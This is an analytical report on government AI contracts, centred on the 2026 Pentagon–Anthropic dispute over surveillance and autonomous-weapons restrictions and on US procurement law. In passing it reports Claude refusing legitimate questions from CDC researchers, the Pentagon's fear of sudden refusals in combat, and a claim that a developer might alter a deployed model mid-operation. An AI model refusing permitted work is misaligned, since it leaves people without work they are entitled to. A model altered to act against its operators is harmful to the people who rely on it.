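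Politics and corruption can also outweigh the effect of contract design. In the 2006 regressions, governments were more likely to reopen concessions in the year after a national election. *When and How to Use Public-Private Partnerships in Infrastructure* cites a study of the Brazilian construction company Odebrecht, in which renegotiation averaged 71 per cent of the initial investment on projects where the company paid bribes and 6 per cent where it did not. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Chile's two kinds of contract.

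For safety obligations, the causes of renegotiation matter more than the overall rate. An AI developer that wants to drop a test will usually want to save money or release a model sooner, and a guarantee against weak demand would not make the test cheaper or faster. The guarantee could still help a developer that was cutting safety work because sales had collapsed and it was short of cash. It would then work much as it does for a toll road in a recession, provided the guaranteed revenue was high enough and the government kept honouring the guarantee.

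## Safety terms reopened in US defence AI contracts, 2025 to 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop two use restrictions on its Claude models. Anthropic, whose sales were growing quickly, refused. Three other developers accepted broader terms for work on the military's classified networks, and one of them, OpenAI, reopened its agreement within days to tighten it. Money explains little of these events, so the case mainly shows what a revenue guarantee would not prevent.

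### The agreements of 2025

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI made agreements with the Pentagon in mid-2025 under which each could earn up to $200 million for building prototypes. The official announcements gave few details, but in 2026 a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the firms agreed to develop tools for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting" and to brief officials on what their models could do. In return, the Pentagon could give them sensitive information, such as test data and briefings on military missions.

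In the papers, all four firms were to forecast the risks their next models might pose, a task that resembles a safety obligation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that firms have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. A forecast does not itself restrict a model, and the published extracts include no duty to hold one back if the forecast is bad.

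Anthropic's two use restrictions covered mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Accounts differ on where the restrictions appeared. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post by the blogger thezvi that draws partly on private sources, places them in the 2025 contract itself. PPC Land, relaying a report by Ars Technica, places them in Anthropic's usage policy. Both could be right if the contract referred to the policy, as OpenAI's 2025 award did.

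It is also unclear whether the Pentagon wanted to change an old contract or sign a new one. The Intercept says the dispute was over a follow-up agreement to put Claude on classified networks. But Claude was already running on them through Anthropic's partnership with the software company Palantir, and thezvi says the 2025 contract covered this use. If the parties were only negotiating a new agreement, they were not reopening the old one. However, the Pentagon threatened to cancel the existing contract unless Anthropic agreed to new terms, which is close enough to renegotiation for the theory to apply.

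### The instruction to allow "any lawful use"

The demand followed from an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January 2026. He told officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

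The strategy also put pressure on safety obligations. Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A developer that needed two months of extra testing before military use would not meet it. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to faster deployment, and set up a board that could waive any requirement not imposed by statute. He wrote that the military had to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model's behaviour departs from what its makers or users intend.

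Hegseth also ordered managers to build AI systems from parts that they could replace quickly without the main contractor's help. This bears on hold-up because the Pentagon would depend less on any one developer and so have less to lose from a quarrel with one. In February, though, the Pentagon still depended heavily on Claude.

### The ultimatum and the refusal

By mid-February, Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating for months. PPC Land traces the breakdown in talks to the Pentagon's plan to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. Relations worsened over the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which US forces had used Claude. A senior official claimed that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about Claude's use in the raid in a way that implied disapproval, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens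 to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or discussing them with other firms beyond routine technical matters.

Anthropic was willing to loosen some of its terms. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* reported that the company wanted to keep only the limits on surveillance and on weapons that fire with no human involvement. According to thezvi, the two sides agreed on most of the wording and may have been close on weapons. One remaining disagreement was over a sentence in which the Pentagon would promise human oversight, and the ability to override or disable the system, "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers thought "as appropriate" would let the Pentagon decide when the promise applied.

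According to the same account, the Pentagon offered late in the talks to drop most uses of the phrase, but insisted on being able to analyse large amounts of commercial and public data about Americans. Anthropic would not agree. Nobody else can check the sources for this part of the account, though it is consistent with the concern about purchased data that Anthropic expressed publicly.

Hegseth summoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a meeting on 24 February. A defence official described it in advance as an ultimatum, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Amodei refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production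 Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force the safeguards' removal. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. The Pentagon also applied the supply-chain label under two laws. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that an appeals court upheld one of them in September.

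### What the other developers accepted

xAI had already signed. Its Grok model became the second that the military could use on classified networks, and the firm accepted the "all lawful use" standard. xAI, OpenAI and Google had all earlier lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work. That concession cost them less. A source told Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* that unclassified users would mostly be making presentation slides.

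OpenAI's Sam Altman contacted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, a day after the ultimatum to Anthropic, and they had a framework within 24 hours, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. OpenAI and the Pentagon reached agreement on 27 February. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but also relied on other protections. The models would run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field. OpenAI would control the monitoring software, have security-cleared staff involved, and be able to end the contract if the government broke the terms. It also asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and to try to resolve its dispute with Anthropic.

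Google agreed to "all lawful use" in late April. Its contract includes a statement that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Tom's Hardware reports that the contract denies Google any right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

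| Developer | Classified agreement | Permitted use | Published or reported limits | Control of safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 2026 | All lawful use | None reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI | February 2026, amended in March | All lawful purposes | Clauses on surveillance, weapons and high-stakes decisions | OpenAI claims full discretion |
| Google | April 2026 | All lawful use | Statement on surveillance and weapons | Google must help adjust them on request |
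| Anthropic | Refused | Wanted two exceptions | Mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons | Under negotiation |

Google's duty to adjust its filters is probably the most important difference between its terms and OpenAI's. Filters can block uses that a written restriction only prohibits. If Google has to loosen its filters on request, the government can get those uses unblocked without changing the written restriction, and a count of changes to use restrictions would not include this.

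By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements for classified work with xAI, Google and six other technology companies, according to Harris and Cho. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon were among those that accepted similar terms (Fortune, 2026). In June Trump ordered agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Crowell & Moring, 2026). After that, a developer that wanted its own use restrictions could no longer treat the Pentagon's position as negotiable.

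### OpenAI reopens its agreement

OpenAI's agreement drew criticism as soon as the company announced it. Employees publicly questioned it, and some customers cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Claude. Altman then asked Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By 2 March they had agreed on new wording but had not formally signed it.

The first version limited the monitoring of Americans' "private information". Officials could have argued that this did not cover location records and browsing histories that the government buys from data brokers. The amendment fills this gap by recording the Pentagon's understanding that the contract prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a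 separate agreement to use its services, but the published wording does not include this requirement.

This renegotiation tightened the term, at least on paper, but critics doubted how much it would restrict. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept (*OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, 2026) that the Pentagon might not regard building files on citizens from purchased data as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. A former Pentagon official made a similar complaint about the word "intentional", since an agency that collects Americans' data while watching foreigners can say the collection was unintentional.

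The amendment may conflict with the Pentagon's statement that it would never accept a supplier's limit on a lawful use. Buying Americans' data is at least partly lawful, and the Pentagon has done it for years. If the new clause stops officials from using OpenAI's models on such data, the Pentagon has accepted such a limit. If the clause bars only uses that were already unlawful, the critics are right. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute with Anthropic "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". It could equally show that the Pentagon cared less about the limit than about which company was asking for it, or how publicly.

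OpenAI was in a good position to ask for changes. The Pentagon had just broken with its only established supplier of classified AI, and losing the replacement in the same week would have been embarrassing. The Pentagon was therefore likely to agree, and OpenAI was unlikely to lose the contract by asking. Public criticism also gave OpenAI more to gain from the changes.

### The disputed clause on refusals

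The released papers also include a request that OpenAI weaken its model's safeguards. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes contract version P00003, which lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI must deliver and defines them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate paper that both parties signed on 6 February.

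OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans said that the document appears to be an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not contain it. Pentagon spokesman Jacob Bliss said that no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

Several facts suggest that the document was the signed contract. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and some days after that said the document was not the final version. The Pentagon promised to provide the correct version but gave no date.

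The February signature proves that the parties agreed to some version of P00003, but not which wording they signed. Bliss's statement covers only active contracts, so it would still be true if the phrase had been in force for three weeks and then been dropped in the agreement of 27 February. OpenAI's denial is broader and would be false in that case. The later agreement has a section with the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted all of its text. The officials who released the papers may have made an honest mistake, or OpenAI may have agreed to the clause and not want to acknowledge it. Both explanations are equally plausible until someone publishes the signed version.

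On either account, the Pentagon proposed the language, but it is less certain what the language would have required. Suppose a model refuses 100 of every 1,000 military requests, and 80 of those refusals are mistakes, such as declining to help a bomb-disposal team identify an explosive. Correcting the mistakes would cut the refusal rate from 10 per cent to 2 per cent without allowing any harmful use, while removing every safeguard would cut it to zero. "Minimal" could describe either result. Khlaaf thinks it probably means few safeguards or none.

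OpenAI's February agreement has another redacted section, headed "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the papers it holds on Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for those firms' classified agreements, so the difference may only reflect which papers the government had released.

### The arguments about use restrictions

The Pentagon mainly argues that the military answers to the law and to elected leaders, and that a private company should not have a veto over legal operations. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's lawsuits, wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that the department says it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools.

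Officials also say the restrictions are impractical because the boundaries of Anthropic's two categories are unclear. They say they cannot negotiate each use or risk having Claude block one unexpectedly. For example, an analyst might be following a foreign agent who telephones 50 people in the United States. If Claude classified this as mass surveillance and refused to continue, the agent might get away. In combat, a refusal could lead to deaths. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, told Axios that the dispute was ultimately about the troops and the safety of the American people.

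Anthropic accepts that the military makes military decisions. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argues that a supplier may exclude broad areas of use from a sale, but he wants no part in operational decisions. He thinks that fully autonomous weapons may one day be vital to defence, but that current models are too unreliable to control them and would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving their reliability, but by his account the Pentagon did not accept.

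One of Axios's sources said reliability is hard to establish because developers don't fully understand how their models will behave in every situation, and so cannot rule out a rare disaster. If the military used a model a million times and each use carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of catastrophic error, the chance of at least one such error would be about 63 per cent. But waiting to deploy autonomous weapons also has risks, since one might be the only thing fast enough to stop a swarm of hostile drones. Test results could narrow this disagreement.

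Amodei argues that where mass surveillance using AI is legal, it is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and in the past nobody had time to combine them all, but AI can assemble them into a picture of every person's life at once. A contract that permits every lawful use offers no protection against this surveillance, and better technology would make the problem worse.

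The Pentagon can answer that Congress, not Anthropic, should change the law. That is a strong reply in principle, but a weaker reason to punish a company for declining to sell, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor. Little public evidence supports the Pentagon's fear of sudden refusals. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude, and thezvi found no claim that Claude had wrongly refused a request. However, both are sympathetic to Anthropic, and failures on classified networks might never become public.

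### How well the theory fits

The theory predicts that governments will press against use restrictions, and the Pentagon did. But it seems to have been in a poor position to start a dispute in February, when Claude was the only model on its classified networks for most of the month. A senior official conceded that rival models "are just behind" for specialised government work, and another said that separating from Anthropic would be "an enormous pain". In the condition for asking, pG > c + qV, V is the value of what the asking party might lose, and here it was large.

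The Pentagon's negotiations with other developers help to explain why it went ahead. It was discussing the same standard with Google, OpenAI and xAI, and one of Axios's sources acknowledged that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. Suppose unrestricted use of Claude was worth $60 million to the Pentagon and Anthropic had a 40 per cent chance of agreeing, so the expected gain from asking was $24 million. If there was also a 50 per cent chance of losing Claude, at a cost of $100 million in disruption, the expected loss was $50 million and the demand was not worth making. But if a public fight also made each of the other three developers 20 percentage points more likely to accept, and each acceptance was worth $60 million, the expected gain rises by $36 million to $60 million, which is enough to justify the demand.

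Competition among suppliers also had a different effect here than in the concessions Guasch studied, where he thought it made renegotiation rarer. The Pentagon was the party asking for new terms, and having rival suppliers encouraged it to ask. When Google signed, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority. Having four suppliers better protects an agency against a developer that wants to drop a safety obligation, but it also makes the agency better able to make developers drop their use restrictions.

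The contract was small for Anthropic. In February its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the full $200 million ceiling equalled about five days of revenue. By May revenue had passed $47 billion a year, and the ceiling equalled less than two days. The Pentagon may have committed much less than the ceiling, as it did for OpenAI. Amodei says that Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If so, it had already accepted a bigger loss than losing this contract could cause.

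The usual hold-up model therefore doesn't account for where the pressure came from. The Pentagon threatened both the contract and Anthropic's business with other customers, because a supply-chain risk label would discourage defence contractors from using Claude. Anthropic told a court that the administration's ban could cost it billions of dollars in revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). This is Anthropic's own estimate, made in litigation, but even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's $200 million ceiling.

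Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military had a replacement, and did not use the Pentagon's dependence to get anything in return. It may have been acting on principle, as it says, but refusing also had commercial benefits. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump's order. The exclusion did not keep investors away. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. A smaller developer might have faced the same threat without these benefits.

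### What a revenue floor could have changed

A revenue floor would probably not have prevented the dispute. Anthropic did not ask for new terms, and the Pentagon's reasons for wanting the restrictions removed had nothing to do with Anthropic's income. Anthropic was also not short of customers. If the government had guaranteed 90 per cent of a $14 billion annual revenue forecast, the floor would have been $12.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year by May, so the government would have paid nothing.

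A committed purchase might have restrained the Pentagon if it still had to pay after ending the contract. Suppose it had promised to buy $200 million of services and still owed $150 million when the talks broke down. In the example above, a 50 per cent chance of paying that $150 million and getting nothing in return would raise the expected loss from $50 million to $125 million, well above the $60 million gain. But the officials who make such a demand don't pay the money themselves, and $150 million is a tiny part of a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion. The commitment would also do little to restrain the Pentagon if the government could cancel it cheaply.

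Guaranteed revenue could just as easily have weakened the restrictions. A developer with $400 million in annual revenue, half of it guaranteed by the Pentagon, would find it far harder than Anthropic did to refuse to drop them. The government could even make the guarantee conditional on the developer accepting "any lawful use". Splitting the guarantee between agencies would offer little protection, since Trump's order applied to all of them.

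The government did not guarantee Anthropic any revenue in its later dealings with the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with the General Services Administration that gives civilian agencies a 40 per cent discount on Claude. Agencies pay for what they use, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that there is no minimum spending commitment. Anthropic says weekly use of its government product had grown about eightfold since February. Without a guarantee, the company has little government revenue to lose in any one dispute, but it has also gained customers who would find it inconvenient to leave.

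A revenue floor might also have weakened the pressure on OpenAI to tighten its surveillance clause. Customers were leaving, and a floor that covered all of OpenAI's revenue would have reduced the resulting losses. Employees would still have objected, and their objections might have been enough on their own. But lost sales are one of the few ways people outside a contract can influence its safety terms, and protecting a developer from weak demand reduces that influence.

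## What the law lets a government change, cancel or promise

If a government guarantees a developer $90 million but can cancel the guarantee for $10 million, the developer can count on only $10 million. US agencies have broad rights to cancel their purchases. In September 2026 an appeals court also allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic from defence work after the company refused a contract term.

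### Which changes need the seller's consent

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause for commercial products and services, 52.212-4, lets the parties change the contract's terms only by written agreement. An agency that buys AI as a commercial service therefore needs the developer's signature to remove a use restriction, and the developer needs the agency's signature to drop a safety test.

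For services that are not commercial, such as building a custom system, the agency can order some changes without the developer's consent. It can change the description of the work and when or where the developer does it, as long as the change stays within the contract's general scope. If an agency orders an extra round of security tests that costs $2 million, the developer has to run them and can claim a higher price, but it can't drop a test without the agency's consent.

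Even if both sides agree to a change outside the contract's general scope, a competitor can object that the agency should have held a new competition. In *AT&T Communications v. Wiltel* (1993), a federal appeals court asked whether the original bidders could reasonably have expected such a change. Officials also generally can't give up one of the government's contractual rights without getting something in return. An agency that drops a $10 million test should therefore get a discount or some other benefit, although a discount wouldn't make the people the test was meant to protect any safer.

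These rules don't automatically apply to "other transactions", the type of agreement the Pentagon used for its 2025 AI awards. In these agreements, the parties negotiate their own terms on changes and cancellation. The public announcements of the 2025 awards did not include those terms.

Officials may add GSA's new AI clause to existing contracts, but for commercial purchases they normally need the seller to agree. GSA usually updates its long-running supply contracts by sending every seller the same modification to sign. A seller can refuse, but GSA can cancel such a contract on 30 days' notice, so the right to refuse protects only a seller that can afford to lose the contract.

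### What the government pays when it cancels

When the government terminates a commercial contract for convenience, the seller receives the same share of the price as the share of the work it has done, plus reasonable charges it can show resulted from the termination. Under other fixed-price contracts, the seller generally recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on completed work. The seller does not receive the profit it expected on the unfinished work in either case.

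Suppose a developer has a one-year contract for $100 million and expects costs of $80 million, both spread evenly over the year. If the agency cancels after three months, the developer receives $25 million for work that cost it $20 million, and loses the $15 million profit it expected from the other nine months. If it also leased computing capacity for the whole year, it could claim some of that cost, but probably not if it can use the capacity to serve other customers.

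A seller who challenges a termination usually has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion, and courts presume that officials act in good faith. Leaving the termination clause out of the contract may not protect the seller. In *G.L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), a court read the standard clause into a contract that should have contained it.

A minimum order gives the seller somewhat firmer protection, but only up to the minimum. In *Travel Centre v. Barram* (2001), a travel company complained that the government had sent it far less business than estimated. The contract guaranteed only $100 in revenue, and the court held that the company could not reasonably have expected more. If the government orders less than the minimum, it may owe only the seller's loss. For example, if a government agency promised to order $2 million of services but ordered nothing, and the developer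 avoided $1.6 million in costs as a result, the developer's loss would be about $400,000.

### Promises that last longer than a budget

Much of the money that agencies spend on services comes from Congress one year at a time. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, unless another law allows it. This is one reason agencies use option years, which they can decline.

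A multi-year contract is an exception that can cover up to five years of purchases. If Congress doesn't fund a later year, the agency cancels the remaining years and pays a charge no higher than the cancellation ceiling stated in the contract. The ceiling normally falls each year as the seller recovers its start-up costs. Suppose a developer spends $50 million preparing for a five-year contract worth $60 million a year, and the ceiling is $40 million after the first year and $30 million after the second. If funding stops after two years, the developer can collect at most $30 million, although it expected another $180 million in sales.

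The Pentagon can use multi-year contracts for equipment only if it expects a stable design and no excessive technical risk. A frontier model that its developer will replace within months would fit such a test badly.

A revenue floor would be even harder to fit into these rules, because nobody knows in advance how much the government will owe. The $90 million floor described earlier had an expected cost of $9 million a year, but the government would owe the full $90 million if the developer sold nothing. Officials generally can't make open-ended promises to pay, so an agency would probably have to set aside the whole $90 million. This would avoid South Korea's mistake of leaving the cost to later budgets, but it would tie up ten times the expected cost. Congress could make an exception. A 1990 law already lets agencies budget for loan guarantees at their expected cost.

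### When changing policy creates a debt

The government sometimes owes damages when it changes a policy it has promised to keep. During the American savings-bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators encouraged healthy banks to take over failing ones whose liabilities exceeded their assets. They agreed that buyers could record the gap as "goodwill" and count it towards the capital they had to hold. For one buyer, Glendale Federal, the gap was $734 million. A 1989 law ended this arrangement, and regulators seized two of the three banks that later sued.

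In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the government owed damages for breaking its agreements with banks when Congress changed the law. Congress remained free to change the law, but the agreements made the government bear the cost to the banks if it did. The government argued that it should not be liable for a public law that happened to prevent it from keeping a contract. The lead opinion rejected this defence because the law had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its promises.

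The banks waited years for their money. A trial judge awarded Glendale $909 million in 1999, but an appeals court overturned the award. The final sum of about $381 million was upheld in 2004.

An AI developer could make a similar claim if a new administration repudiated its revenue floor. But the agreements in *Winstar*, unlike ordinary government purchases, did not include a right to terminate for convenience. If the floor were part of an ordinary contract, the agency could cancel the contract without breaching it. The developer would need a clause setting what the government owed on cancellation, and officials would need the legal authority to agree to that clause.

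A guarantee written into a statute may be harder to escape. In the Affordable Care Act, Congress promised to cover part of health insurers' losses from 2014 to 2016 if their costs were much higher than expected, and required insurers with unusually low costs to hand over part of their gains. Losses were far larger than gains, and Congress then barred the responsible agency from using its main funds to pay the difference. In *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the government still owed insurers more than $12 billion because Congress had never repealed the promise.

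Several insurers had closed by then. A developer in the same position might run out of money before it won its case, so it would have good reason to accept worse terms in exchange for immediate payment.

### Exclusion as a bargaining tool

When a government cancels a contract, the developer loses one customer, but if the government excludes the developer, it can also lose sales to other government contractors. When Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion on 27 February 2026, he declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

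The negotiations still continued. On 4 March, Emil Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with new contract wording attached, and said, "I think we are very close here." The judge in Anthropic's California lawsuit found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company, two days earlier, as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026)). The email suggests that exclusion was at least partly a way to pressure Anthropic. But if the Pentagon saw the use restrictions themselves as the danger, it could have believed the threat was real and still expected a new contract to remove it.

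Congress passed the older of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after becoming concerned in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military technology to attack. The secretary can use it to exclude a supplier from certain national security systems, but must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. The law does not let the secretary order defence contractors to stop unrelated business with the supplier. The other law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines the risk more broadly.

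### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations separately, because a challenge under the 2018 law goes directly to the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
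| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give advance notice | Unlawful | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation fell outside § 3252. The government's whole justification was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. Once the military has installed a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut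 it down or see what users ask it, and the Pentagon tests each new model before approving it.

The D.C. Circuit majority relied on how Anthropic trains Claude before delivery. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

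The majority also had some evidence that Claude might refuse legitimate work. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority cited an agency whose researchers could not get Claude to answer their questions. The agency appears to be the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose case came up repeatedly in the California lawsuit. The CDC had been using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model instead of the version built for national security, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that Claude sometimes refuses legitimate work, but it is weak evidence of how the national security version would behave in combat.

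The Pentagon also worried about having to ask permission. In a court declaration, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would need to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. If that is what they meant, the concern was reasonable, because a commander might have only minutes to decide. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

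Both courts accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but they disagreed about whether it could go further. The D.C. Circuit said that cancelling the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much, and that the Pentagon did not have to review every system that used Claude before making a "clean break". The majority also doubted that the exclusion had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion. In April the same court had declined to suspend the exclusion during the case. Part of that order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites evidence that Anthropic had gained financially from its refusal. A small developer that sold mainly to defence contractors might not survive the same treatment.

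Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, like the sabotage and malicious functions listed before it. Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could exclude any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction in good faith. The National Law Review agrees that the ruling could reach far beyond Anthropic, because a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also meet the definition.

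The ruling also affects safety obligations. A contract might require a developer to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but according to Mondaq, such training and guardrails can count as manipulation if they risk disrupting something the government needs. The developer could then give one official grounds to exclude it by doing what another official required. The secretary would still have to find that there is a national security risk and that no less intrusive measure could reasonably address it, but the majority deferred heavily to his judgment on both points.

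### Where the litigation stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a prediction, and Anthropic could still lose at a rehearing.

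The California ruling also remains in force. Axios expected the government to appeal, but National Law Review reported no further action in the case when it covered the D.C. Circuit's decision. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needs only one valid designation to exclude Anthropic, so the California victory doesn't restore its defence work. The Pentagon has since told MeriTalk that it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

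The surviving exclusion is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth announced. The standard clause that applies it bars contractors from using excluded products in performing a government contract, but not in unrelated work. The Pentagon must also post a formal order in the government's contractor database before it can apply the exclusion broadly, and it had not done so by 19 October, according to Steptoe. Some contractors may still drop Claude completely, because removing it is easier than proving which employees used it for which job.

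### What a cancellable floor is worth

The right to cancel cheaply removes much of the restraint that guaranteed revenue might place on the government. In the earlier example, a commitment that would still cost the Pentagon $150 million after the relationship ended made demanding looser use restrictions not worth the risk. If the Pentagon could cancel that commitment for $10 million, its expected loss would fall to $55 million, less than the $60 million expected gain, and the demand would be worthwhile again.

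The government also has the strongest reason to cancel a revenue floor when the developer most needs it. If it cancelled the $90 million floor in half of the bad years, before paying, the expected payment would fall from $9 million to $4.5 million. A developer that had borrowed against the floor could then be worse off than if it had never received a guarantee.

Exclusion adds to this problem. Suppose a developer earns $60 million a year from defence contractors and has another $90 million guaranteed by the Pentagon. If exclusion ended both, the developer would lose $150 million, compared with $60 million without the guarantee. A guarantee meant to make the developer more secure would therefore give it more reason to give up a use restriction. The developer could sue for the lost payments, but the Pentagon would argue that a lawful exclusion had ended its duty to pay.

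A contract could reduce this leverage by committing the money at signing and fixing the amount owed if the government cancels or excludes the developer. That payment should not be due when the developer has broken a safety obligation, or the government would have to pay to stop using an unsafe model. The contract would also need to cover temporary suspensions. If a developer kept collecting guaranteed payments while an agency suspended its model under GSA's new clause, it would have less reason to restore guardrails it had weakened.

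### Rules that restrain amendments

A government could also protect safety terms directly, by making them harder to change. Article 72 of the European Union's Directive 2014/24 limits changes to public contracts so that the winner of a competition can't later obtain terms that its rivals never had a chance to bid on. A substantial change normally requires a new competition. A change is substantial if, for example, it shifts the economic balance in the contractor's favour in a way the contract did not provide for, or if the new terms would have attracted other bidders to the original competition.

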